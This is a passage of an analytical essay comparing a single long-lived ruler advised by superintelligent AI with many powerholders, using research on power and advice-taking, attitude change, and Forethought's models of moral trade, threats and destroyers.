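cousin_it thinks that how rulers treat people depends mostly on how much power they have over them, just as a department head may bully a junior clerk but not a senior one. Leopold II's character alone can't explain why he treated Belgians so much better than the Congolese, because the same man ruled both. In Belgium he had to deal with a constitution, a parliament and voters. The Congo Free State was his personal possession from 1885 to 1908, and the people living there had no lawful way to restrain him.

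The comparison does not settle the dispute, even if we set aside the profits from rubber. Leopold had almost absolute power over the Congolese, but his hold on the Congo was insecure. The colony nearly went bankrupt around 1890, and an international campaign against the atrocities later pushed him to hand it over to Belgium. Herd could therefore count him as a ruler with contested power. No past ruler has been secure enough to show which of the two explanations is right.

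Being safe from overthrow would not make a ruler feel secure in every way. One commenter points out that many people today are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. A dictator with the same worry might reshape a whole culture to stay popular. Herd agrees that this motive could survive, but he thinks it is far weaker than the fear of torture and that the easiest way to win people's approval is to give them what they want. That may work with subjects, but a ruler who cares about looking wise may also dislike an adviser who keeps proving the ruler wrong.

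### Power and advice

Psychologists can test whether people still take advice when made to feel powerful for a few minutes, though they can't give anyone absolute power. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, asked people to make estimates, such as the weights of three strangers in photographs. Some participants then wrote about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Finally, everyone saw an adviser's estimates and gave a final answer.

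The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 155 has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. When the guesser and the adviser are equally well informed, a weight of 0.5 usually gives the most accurate answer. In the second experiment, 132 students estimated the value of coins in jars. The average weight was 0.63 among those who felt powerless and 0.14 among those who felt powerful, and many people ignored the advice completely.

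| Adviser | Advice ignored by people who felt powerful | Advice ignored by people who felt powerless |
|---|---|---|
| Random earlier participant | 65.6% | 25.7% |
| Inexperienced | 67.7% | 23.3% |
| Had practised with feedback | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| Average performer | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| Top 5% of performers | 56.0% | 6.7% |

People who felt powerless listened more when the adviser was good, but people who felt powerful did not. Tost and colleagues think powerful people see an expert as a challenge to their standing and compete over who is right. In their third experiment, feeling powerful made people more competitive when the adviser was an expert (5.70 against 4.32 on a seven-point scale), but made little difference when the adviser was average.

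The fourth experiment tested this more directly. All 202 participants wrote about having power and then learned they would later either cooperate or compete with their adviser. Those who expected to compete ignored experts 38.7% of the time, compared with 15.1% for those who expected to cooperate.

These results give Herd some support, since they suggest that powerful people stop listening partly because they feel threatened. The researchers propose making decision-makers feel secure about their status, so that experts seem less threatening, though they did not test this. The fourth experiment had no group that felt powerless, so we can't tell whether the prospect of cooperation helps powerful people in particular or makes anyone listen more.

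Other results fit Herd's view less well. Powerful people ignored average advisers more often than powerless people did, even though those advisers made them no more competitive. In the third experiment, competitiveness and confidence explained only part of the effect of power. Feeling powerful may therefore make people less interested in advice even when nobody threatens them, in which case making a ruler secure would not solve the problem.

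The threat in these experiments was also to people's standing rather than their hold on a position, since nobody could remove them from one. A superintelligent adviser would know more than the ruler about almost everything, for as long as the ruler lived. A ruler with no fear of rebellion might still resent this, or might find it no more humiliating than losing to a calculator at arithmetic. In the second case, Herd's hopes would seem more plausible.

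Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of this paper's authors, in May 2025 after allegations of research misconduct, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). She denies any misconduct, as Byrne (2025) reports in *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*. Many Co-Authors, a project that asked her collaborators where their data came from, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's experiments. The project has not checked the collaborators' answers, and her involvement is not evidence that these data are faulty, but it is a further reason to want support from researchers who worked without her.

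*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), reports four studies. In each, people with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgment. One study surveyed 208 people about to start business school and asked their co-workers how well they took advice, so the pattern is not limited to laboratory games. In the last study, the people with more power were also less accurate.

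This does not replicate the finding that matters most to Herd, that competitiveness is partly to blame, because See and colleagues looked at confidence, mood and whether people consider others' points of view. The evidence for that finding still comes from the experiments Gino worked on.

Power may sometimes help people think for themselves. See and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who felt powerful were more willing to admit that a task was boring after others had praised it. They also note that powerful people can be good at concentrating on information that serves their goals. A ruler who badly wanted to get ethics right might therefore seek out good advice and resist popular mistakes, but a ruler with other goals might concentrate just as well on information that serves those.

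No experiment can settle what absolute power would do, because participants know that the experimenter can take back any power they are given. Most of these experiments also lasted less than an afternoon and concerned facts, while the ruler would have to judge moral questions for centuries. The results make it hard to assume that power opens minds by default, but they don't show whether people would adjust to complete security after fifty years.

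### Time to experiment

Whatever power does to a ruler, a long life gives them more reason to try new things, because they have more years to enjoy the benefits. Suppose a known policy is worth 1 a year. An untried policy is worth 2 a year with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, and a one-year trial will reveal which. The trial year is worth 0.6 on average, 0.4 less than the known policy, but it gives the ruler a 0.3 chance of gaining an extra 1 in every later year.

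If the ruler values each year at *δ* times the one before, the expected gain is worth 0.3*δ*/(1 − *δ*). This is more than 0.4 whenever *δ* is above 4/7 (about 0.57), so only an extremely impatient ruler should skip the trial.

Someone who cared equally about every year would, on average, come out ahead from this trial after only two more years. A long life matters more when the untried policy is unlikely to work. If it had only a 1% chance, the trial would lose 0.98 and the expected gain afterward would be 0.01 a year, so breaking even would take 98 years. Someone with three centuries left would therefore have a selfish reason to try it that someone with 40 years left would lack.

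This is an advantage because a near-best future may depend on ideas that look unlikely today. But the ruler has to care about the distant future as well as live to see it. With a 1% chance of success, the trial is worthwhile only if *δ* is above about 0.99, so even an immortal ruler who discounted the future by 2% a year would refuse it. Mortal people can also plan beyond their own lives if they care about their descendants, although few governments plan for 98 years.

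The trial described so far gives a clear answer after one year, but real results depend partly on luck. Michael Rothschild's *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974) considers a shop that does not know which of two prices would earn more and can learn only by charging them. If the shop values future profits less than present ones, its best plan may be to stop experimenting at some point, even though it might then charge the worse price for ever. Two identical shops can settle on different prices because one of them had an unlucky start.

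The same thing could happen to a ruler. Suppose the untried policy, if it is good, yields 2.5 in four years out of five and nothing in the fifth, which still averages 2 a year. If it is bad, it always yields nothing. The ruler again starts with 30% confidence that it is good. After one year in which the policy yielded nothing, that confidence falls to about 8%, and after two such years it falls to under 2%.

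A ruler with a *δ* of 0.9 should give up once confidence falls below about 11%, so a single bad year ends the experiment. If the policy is good, the ruler has a 20% chance of abandoning it for ever. With a *δ* of 0.99, the ruler should keep going until confidence falls to about 1.2%, which takes three bad years in a row. The chance of abandoning a good policy is then 0.8%. Patience makes this mistake much rarer, but a ruler who discounts the future at all can still make it, and living longer does not correct it once the experiments have stopped.

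A society with many powerholders has some protection against bad luck, because one of them may have better luck with a policy and the others can copy it. A single ruler could get much the same protection by trying the policy in ten provinces at once.

A ruler who runs moral experiments judges the results by values that may themselves be wrong, and neither more time nor more provinces to test in can solve this problem. A shop owner can count the shop's money whatever they believe. But suppose the ruler stops the games in Rome for a year and judges the result by how much they miss the games, giving no weight to the gladiators. That year will look like a failure, and so will every later trial, so more evidence would only make the ruler more confident that the games should continue.

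This could change if the trial altered the ruler's values. A ruler who spent the year getting to know former gladiators might begin to care about them, and would then judge the same result differently. So a lot depends on how often adults change their minds.

### How much adults change

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that researchers dropped the question from a major survey. Opinion could have shifted because many people changed their minds, or because people with the old view died and others with a different view took their place. A society can change in both ways, but a ruler who never dies can change only in the first.

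Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to find out which kind of change is more common. They used 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of Americans between 2006 and 2014, each group three times over four years. This is difficult because people often give a new answer without changing their minds.

Suppose a woman says in the first interview that working mothers have colder relationships with their children, and in the second that they do not. If she has really changed her mind, her second answer is the best guide to her third. If she has a settled view and her second answer reflected a passing mood, her first answer is just as good a guide. The first possibility is *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ, where *y*ₜ is her new answer, *y*ₜ₋₁ is her last one, and *v*ₜ is whatever has influenced her since. The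 second is *y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ, where each answer starts from the same settled view *U*.

Kiley and Vaisey found that the second pattern fitted most of the data better. Most of the apparent change was temporary or came from measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, on prominent public issues, and in social behaviour such as going to church. This counts against Herd's belief that people change more than we usually assume, at least for ordinary adults over a few years.

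But four years is very short compared with the ruler's life. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, notes that studies following people for longer have often found that attitudes change after major life events. He uses six long-running surveys to develop an account in which early experiences have lasting effects but adults can still adapt. A ruler would have time for many such events, but might avoid the ones that force people to adapt, such as losing a job or growing old.

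*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers have disagreed partly because they asked whether people change instead of how much. For a ruler who lives for centuries, even a little change could add up. Suppose the ruler has a 5% chance each decade of permanently coming to believe that digital people matter. If that chance stays the same, they have a 79% chance of doing so within three centuries. If it halves every decade as their views become more settled, they have only about a 10% chance, and another thousand years would hardly raise it.

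Attitudes to same-sex marriage show that adults can change their views quickly. Support in the United States rose from roughly one person in nine in 1988 to nearly half in 2010. Dawn Baunach, in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010* (2012), found that most of this rise came from people changing their minds rather than from younger generations replacing older ones. So on this issue, a population that never aged could have made much of this progress.

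Relying on a single ruler would be riskier. In a 2013 Pew Research Center poll, 14% of Americans said they had changed their minds and now supported same-sex marriage, while 44% still opposed it. If people remembered their earlier views correctly, only about a quarter of the original opponents had changed their minds. That can be enough for a country to change its laws, but a ruler picked at random from those opponents would probably still have been opposed in 2013. Another century might have changed the ruler's mind.

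The most common reason people gave Pew for changing their minds about same-sex marriage was that they knew someone who was gay. Many of them had probably known that person for years before learning that he or she was gay. Gay people came out to relatives and colleagues who had not asked and might not have wanted to know. The ruler could have similar experiences only if people felt safe telling them unwelcome things.

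### When the leading figure goes

New people may also bring ideas that nobody already in a field would have pursued. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas win mainly because their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested something close to this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared what happened in research fields after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active with what happened in similar fields whose leading scientists survived.

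The star's collaborators published much less in the field afterwards, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. Many of them were new to the field. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to be among the most highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over funding or journals to keep outsiders away. The prospect of challenging someone so prominent seems to have been enough to deter them. A well-meaning ruler would be the leading figure in every debate that affected policy, and would never leave. Such a ruler might allow complete freedom of speech and still discourage people from developing views that the ruler was known to reject.

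The effect was modest, however, and citations measure influence better than truth. The fields also kept advancing while their stars were alive, so an eminent person need not stop progress altogether. A ruler could try to create the same opening while still alive, for example by keeping their opinion of Rome secret for fifty years while others debated it. This might help new ideas develop, but the ruler would still have to be open to them at the end.

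### Life extension and stagnation

In *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992), Hans Jonas argued that humanity needs a steady supply of newcomers who see the world for the first time and can wonder at things that habit has made dull for everyone else. In his view, people must die to make room for them. Francis Fukuyama wrote in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that people form their basic outlook early and seldom give it up, so a society in which the old live much longer may change more slowly.

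Defenders of life extension can answer the stagnation objection by saying that people who live longer need not keep every important position. A society of five-hundred-year-olds could limit terms of office, make people change careers and still have some children. These are good replies when many people live long lives, but they don't apply to a single ruler who keeps the top job for centuries, so the objection is stronger against such a ruler than against long life in general.

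Another reply is that old people may become set in their ways partly because their brains age. A treatment that kept the body young would presumably have to keep the brain young too, and might restore some of its flexibility. A little evidence suggests that drugs can do something like this. In *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch* (2013), Judit Gervain and colleagues reported that men who took an epilepsy drug learned to identify musical notes better than men who took a placebo. People usually acquire this skill only as young children. The trial was small, and learning notes is very different from reconsidering your moral views.

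A young brain may not be enough to keep a ruler's mind open if people become rigid because of what they have learned. In Fiechter and Kornell's star-counting experiments, practice made people's repeated guesses more alike, even though their brains had aged little between guesses. A ruler with the brain of a twenty-year-old would still remember three hundred years of defending Rome and every friend who had agreed.

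Bernard Williams described a related problem in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). The essay takes its title from a play about a woman who has been 42 for three hundred years and has become bored and cold. Williams thought that everything that could happen to someone of her character had already happened to her. If her character stayed the same, she would run out of experiences that meant anything to her, but if it changed enough to avoid this, she might have little reason to look forward to the later person's life.

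The second possibility is more encouraging for moral progress than it was for Williams's heroine. A ruler who changed that much could be almost as good as a newcomer, and would have centuries of knowledge that no newcomer has. But the ruler would have to allow the change, and someone who is sure that Rome is a masterpiece has an obvious reason to refuse a treatment that might change their mind.

A ruler who accepted the treatment would become easier to influence in general, and might be persuaded by bad arguments as easily as by good ones. Children, whose minds are flexible, mostly pick up the values of the people around them. The ruler would probably spend the most time with the AI adviser, and so might pick up its values.

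## How many powerholders with correct values are needed

When many people share power, the future may go very well even if most of them have the wrong values, because the few with correct values can trade with the rest.

### What trade can do

Moral trade is an exchange between people with different values that makes the world better according to each person's values. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering, both think the world has improved.

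A small group can gain a lot this way if it wants things that others hardly value. Suppose most people want the Milky Way to be a common-sense utopia and care little about anywhere else, while a few total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible and don't mind where it is. The majority can then take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians.

For example, suppose the utilitarians hold 1% of the power and there are a billion reachable galaxies. If the two groups split every galaxy in proportion to power, the majority would get 99% of the Milky Way and the utilitarians would get 1% of everything. After the trade, the majority has the whole Milky Way and the utilitarians have nearly a hundred times as much as before, so both groups get almost all they want.

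A sole ruler has nobody to make this trade with. A subject might want to fill the other galaxies with good lives, but the ruler already controls everything the subject could offer in return.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) compares trade with a fight for total control. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, each can expect 50 points out of 100. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists care about least, and replace some animals with robots that feel nothing. Each side might value this agreement at 60 points, with no risk of losing everything.

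Trade helps much less when both sides want all the same resources. Two believers who each want the universe to worship a different god have little to offer each other. Sometimes one project can satisfy two views, as when people who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom build a society that has both. But even a perfect combination only doubles what each of two equally powerful parties would have had alone. A hundredfold gain would require a project nearly ideal for a hundred value systems at once.

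### A model of the galaxy trade

*The value of moral diversity* (Forethought, EA Forum, 14 April 2026) turns the galaxy example into a model, which it credits to MacAskill. The model has three types of powerholder. Some have correct values and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as space that no human has touched or endless copies of themselves. Most people are easygoers, who want good lives nearby and don't care much about the rest of the universe.

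Suppose there is an auction for the resources of space. The easygoers bid up prices near home, and the distant galaxies stay cheap. If *B* people with correct values and *R* rivals are equally wealthy on average, they divide the distant galaxies between them, and the future has *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its potential value. If there are only easygoers, the value in the model is zero.

Let *p* be the chance that a randomly chosen powerholder has correct values, *q* the chance that they are a rival, and *N* the number of powerholders. Each is an easygoer with probability 1 − *p* − *q*, so the chance that all of them are easygoers is (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ. Otherwise, at least one person wants the distant galaxies. Anyone who wants them has correct values with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*), so on average that is the share of the distant galaxies that goes to people with correct values. Multiplying this by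 the chance that somebody wants them gives

expected share of value = *p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ].

If *p* and *q* are both one in 10,000, a single ruler has an expected share of 0.0001, the same as the chance that a random person has correct values. The share rises to about 0.09 with 1,000 powerholders and 0.43 with 10,000, and approaches 0.5 as the number grows. At first, each extra person adds another chance of including somebody with correct values. Once the group almost certainly includes people who want the distant galaxies, adding more makes the split more predictable but hardly changes the average share.

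### When nobody knows how rare good values are

If *p* is known, adding powerholders stops helping beyond a fairly clear point. But Forethought's estimate of *p* ranges from one in four to one in a million. To see how this uncertainty matters, suppose *p* is equally likely to be one in 10, one in 100, and so on down to one in a million, and that *q* equals *p* in each case.

| Powerholders | Share if *p* is 1 in 10,000 | Average share over the six values of *p* |
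|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

In the right-hand column, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds about 0.08, because the gains level off at a different point for each possible *p*, and these points are a factor of ten apart. This logarithmic return means that going from 10 powerholders to 100 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, although it takes only 90 extra people instead of 90,000.

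Forethought finds logarithmic returns up to 100,000 or a million powerholders, as long as rivals are roughly as common as people with correct values. The rise is steady because Forethought spreads its guess about *p* evenly over orders of magnitude. Someone sure that *p* and *q* were both one in ten would expect the first ten powerholders to achieve almost 90% of what any number could.

### If rivals are common

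The guess about rivals matters just as much. If *p* is one in 10,000 but one powerholder in ten is a rival, the expected share never gets above 0.001, however many people hold power.

The essay argues that the rates should be similar because rivals and people with correct values have much in common. Both care about distant galaxies and can always use more resources, which is unusual today. But Moorhouse and MacAskill made a less favourable guess in their earlier essay. They suggested that if only a tiny share of people have altruistic preferences, that share is only about ten times higher among people whose wants grow in proportion to resources.

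Suppose this applies to people with correct values, and that they make up one in 10,000 people. They would then make up about one in 1,000 of those competing for the distant galaxies, and could expect a share of 0.001, compared with 0.5 under the equal-rates assumption. These two guesses from the same research organisation differ by a factor of 500, and nobody has data that could show which is closer to the truth.

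Rivals could also become more common. People who reflect with AI help may adopt views on which more is always better, and very rich people may turn to desires they can never fully satisfy.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Many rival powerholders could still do well if they also share some values. MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor develop this idea in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) by imagining a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations. They value their own simulations a thousand times as much as happy civilisations, and everyone else's simulations hardly at all.

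Suppose a million people each control one galaxy, and each values a galaxy of happy civilisations a thousandth as much as a galaxy of simulations of themselves. Acting alone, they would all simulate themselves. If they all agree to build happy civilisations instead, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of happy civilisations, which is a thousand times better by their own values.

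Suppose each of *N* people has one unit of resources and values a unit spent on the shared good *m* times as much as a unit spent on their private good. Each person gets a value of 1 if they spend their unit privately, and *mN* if everyone funds the shared good. A deal to fund it is therefore worth making when *N* ≥ 1/*m*. A sole ruler who owned all million galaxies would gain nothing from such a deal, because any galaxy used for happy civilisations is one the ruler could have filled with copies. The ruler would build happy civilisations only if the ruler valued them at least as much as the copies.

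MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor of Forethought guess that *m* lies between one millionth and 1, with each order of magnitude equally likely, so returns are again logarithmic up to about a million powerholders. They also find it somewhat plausible that people will value private goods billions of times as much as shared ones. If so, the deal would be worthwhile only if power were spread across billions of people.

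Spreading power doesn't help here unless people can also coordinate. In another of their examples, ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. They spend $99 trillion on the shared good if they coordinate and nothing if they don't. A sole decision-maker with the same preferences would also spend nothing. Each person would most like to keep simulating themselves while everyone else pays for the shared good. Governments today get people to contribute by taxing them. Voluntary contracts may not work even with superintelligent help, because people could avoid paying by altering their own minds to stop valuing the shared good.

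The shared good must also be worth having. If everyone had a slight taste for something worthless, the same deal would fill a million galaxies with it. People also may not respond to the deal as the model assumes. Many people today seem to spend a fairly fixed fraction of their money on each kind of good, whatever it costs. Such people would not spend more on the shared good even if others agreed to match it.

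A sole ruler might make a strange version of this deal. Evidential cooperation in large worlds is the idea that, in a big enough universe or multiverse, many distant decision-makers think much as you do, so your choice is evidence about theirs. A ruler who built happy civilisations would have evidence that many rulers elsewhere were doing the same, and might give up some simulations of themselves for that. The number of powerholders on Earth would then matter much less. But the ruler would have to believe that these distant counterparts exist and accept a disputed theory under which such evidence is a reason to act.

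### Ten thousand to a million

Forethought also gives rough numbers for two ways many powerholders might reflect better than one. First, they could meet equals who disagree with them. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from the first ten to 100 powerholders, provided they spend time with one another and don't retreat into the company of sycophantic AIs. Second, one of them might champion a rare but important value. Forethought expects this benefit to continue up to about 10,000 powerholders, by which point the group probably includes a superreflector who would find such values anyway.

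| Source of benefit | Number of powerholders at which gains level off | Guess behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| Equals who challenge one another | 10 to 100 | A judgment about how yes-men affect a lone ruler |
| Champions of rare values | 10,000 | Superreflectors are between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 |
| Someone with correct values who can trade | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | *p* is between 1 in 4 and 1 in a million, and *q* is fairly close to it |
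| Shared moral goods | 1,000,000 | *m* is between 1 and one millionth |

Combining these with the risks from bad actors, Forethought arrives at an optimum of 10,000 to a million powerholders. The guesses in the table aren't based on measurements of anyone's values, and Forethought warns that the results are very sensitive to them. Its best guess is that the true optimum is higher than the models suggest, partly because they leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad ways it can come about. The models support the direction of the argument much better than they support any particular number.

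### The same average, more variation

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the correct moral view. This is true, but a small group is also more likely to consist mostly of people who have it. Suppose 1% of people have correct values. If one ruler is picked at random, there is a 1% chance that someone with correct values holds all the power, and otherwise no one with correct values holds any. If a million powerholders are picked at random, people with correct values will almost certainly hold about 1% of the power. The average share they hold is 1% in both cases.

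Concentrating power therefore makes the outcome more variable without lowering that average. Whether this is bad depends on how much people with correct values can achieve with a small share of power.

- If they achieve value in exact proportion to their share, one ruler and a million powerholders both have an expected value of 0.01.
- Trade could let a small share go further. If the value achieved were the square root of the share, for example, 1% of the power would achieve 10% of the value. The million would then have an expected value of about 0.1, while the ruler's would still be 0.01.
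- If the majority decides everything and bans whatever it dislikes, the good 1% may achieve nothing. The ruler's expected value is still 0.01, so here the ruler does better.

In the second case, value is a concave function of the share of power held by people with correct values, meaning that each extra bit of power adds less than the one before. When people's values don't affect one another, this concavity is why having more powerholders is better than having one. The galaxy model has this feature because the easygoers sell distant resources cheaply. If there were no easygoers, *p* + *q* would equal 1 and the formula would give *p* for every *N*, so the number of powerholders would make no difference.

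People with certain values would even prefer a lottery for sole power to a guaranteed share of it. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this person, a brain made from half the matter in the universe would be only a quarter as valuable as one made from all of it, so they would rather take a 50% chance of controlling everything than be guaranteed control of half. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

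### People who seize power together

These calculations assume that powerholders differ from one another as much as people picked at random from around the world. People who seize power together usually differ much less. They might be colleagues at an AI company, or officials from one government who have agreed with each other for years.

Suppose a thousand people take over, but they belong to 20 cliques, and everyone within a clique would end up with the same values. Then *N* in the model is 20. If *p* and *q* are both one in 10,000, the expected share is about 0.002, compared with 0.09 for a thousand people picked at random. If the cliques all took moral advice from the same AI, *N* might be even lower. *p* could also be lower, since people who seize power may have worse values than average.

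Forethought admits this limitation and thinks it matters less when power is concentrated in a broad class, such as the owners of capital. Its estimates imply that the largest losses come when power falls to a handful of people. It therefore considers it especially important to prevent AI-enabled coups by small groups, more so than diffuse changes such as rising wealth inequality.

### A ruler who gives galaxies away

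The model probably undervalues the future under a ruler who wants only the Milky Way. It treats that future as worthless, as if the distant galaxies would stay empty. But a ruler who doesn't want those galaxies might let other people have them, which fits Herd's argument that such a ruler would give up almost nothing by being generous.

Suppose that any easygoing ruler would let a large and varied population divide up the distant galaxies. That population would achieve *p*/(*p* + *q*) of the potential value. A random ruler has correct values with probability *p* and is easygoing with probability 1 − *p* − *q*, so the expected value is

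*p* + (1 − *p* − *q*) × *p*/(*p* + *q*) = *p*/(*p* + *q*).

This is exactly what an unlimited number of powerholders would achieve. One ruler could therefore do as well as many, on average, by giving away the galaxies they did not want. But the new owners would have to be able to keep them, which would make them powerholders too. If the ruler could take the galaxies back, the new owners would still depend on the ruler's goodwill.

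### Threats and destroyers

When there are more powerholders, more people can threaten one another. Suppose the ruler's Rome belongs to one powerholder among many, and a neighbour offers a star system in exchange for closing the arena. The owner may notice that others will give up resources to prevent cruelty, and threaten to open ten more arenas. Whether or not the neighbour gives in, they will probably wish the owner had never existed. A sole ruler could not make or receive such threats, because there would be no other powerholders.

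Even a few carried-out threats could do enormous damage if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. Suppose that resources used to carry out threats do 20 times as much harm as they could have done good. If threats use up 3% of all resources and everything else goes to the best possible use, the future is worth 0.97 − 20 × 0.03 = 0.37. At 5%, it is worth −0.05, which is worse than extinction.

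People with correct values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who do. If people carry out a small but meaningful number of threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly-great future is likely only on a fairly narrow set of moral views, where value has a ceiling, goods and bads count towards a single total, and bads don't weigh much more than goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill have not studied threats in depth, and are unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or whether it would last. There is little public research on threats, partly because people worry that discussing them makes them more likely.

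Some people might destroy value without wanting anything in return. In one of Forethought's examples, a powerholder who loves spreading through space as fast as possible starts a wasteful race. In another, a powerholder triggers vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. The essay adds these destroyers to the galaxy model as a fourth type, and in that model a single one reduces the value of the future to zero.

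Let *d* be the chance that a powerholder is a destroyer. For the future to have any value, the group must contain no destroyers and at least one person who is not an easygoer. The chance of this is the chance that nobody is a destroyer minus the chance that everybody is an easygoer, so the expected share becomes

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [(1 − *d*)ᴺ − (1 − *d* − *p* − *q*)ᴺ].

In these examples, *p* and *q* are still one in 10,000. If one person in a million is a destroyer, the best number of powerholders is about 27,000, and the expected share is 0.48. With a million powerholders, the expected share is only 0.18, because they probably include a destroyer. If destroyers are as common as people with correct values, the best number falls to about 5,500 and the expected share to 0.19.

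Forethought makes what it calls a wild guess that *d* is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, and finds an optimum of about 10,000 powerholders. It also thinks one person probably couldn't destroy so much, because the others would likely see the danger coming and could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a commitment they could verify.

Destroyers are a reason to prefer thousands of powerholders to billions, but they give little reason to prefer a single ruler, because the formula still gives only *p* at *N* = 1.

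### When one ruler would do better

Let *c* be the chance that a particular ruler ends up with correct values and acts on them, and let *V* be the share of value that many powerholders would achieve on average. If a ruler who succeeds achieves all the value and one who fails achieves none, the ruler does better on average than many powerholders only when *c* is greater than *V*.

With very many powerholders and no threats or destroyers, *V* is *p*/(*p* + *q*). The ruler must then be more than 1/(*p* + *q*) times as likely as an ordinary powerholder to have correct values. If *p* and *q* are both one in 10,000, the threshold is 5,000 times as likely, or a 50% chance. If *p* is still one in 10,000 but one powerholder in ten wants the distant galaxies, the threshold falls to ten times as likely, or a 0.1% chance. If every powerholder wants them, the ruler only has to be more likely than an ordinary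 powerholder to have correct values.

MacAskill's estimate of 5–10% for the future as a whole could serve as another rough value for *V*, though it also covers futures without many powerholders. With that value, the ruler would need a chance of success above 5–10%.

Failure may not be worth exactly zero. If a failed ruler's future has value *f*, the condition becomes

*c* > (*V* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

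If *V* is 0.43, the figure for 10,000 powerholders, and a ruler who fails is still kind enough to achieve 0.2, the chance of success needs to be only 29%. If failed rulers tend to be cruel and their futures are worth −0.2 on average, it needs to be about 53%. Herd's estimate of a 1–10% chance of a truly horrible ruler therefore matters, especially if a horrible future is many times worse than extinction.

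If threats reduced *V* to 0.05, a ruler with a 6% chance of success would be slightly better than many powerholders. If threats made *V* negative, even a ruler certain to leave the galaxies empty would be better.

General optimism about moral reflection is no reason to prefer one ruler to many powerholders. Suppose superintelligent advice would lead 90% of people to correct values and turn the other 10% into rivals. A random ruler would have a 90% chance of success, but many powerholders would also achieve 90% of the value. To do better, the ruler needs some advantage that the others lack. Long life and brilliant advisers are not such an advantage if everyone with power could have them. The only remaining candidate is the effect of secure power, which is disputed.

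Someone who wants to be the ruler may think that *c* is close to 1 in their own case, especially if they are a subjectivist who counts their own idealised values as correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people who don't expect others to converge on their values should therefore seek power for themselves. They imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power who increases it a hundredfold. Judged by that person's own values, this adds only about a millionth of the value that total control would bring. They think most people could do more good by acting on the assumption that many others would converge on correct values. But they make an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, and a person about to take sole control of the first superintelligent AI could do that.
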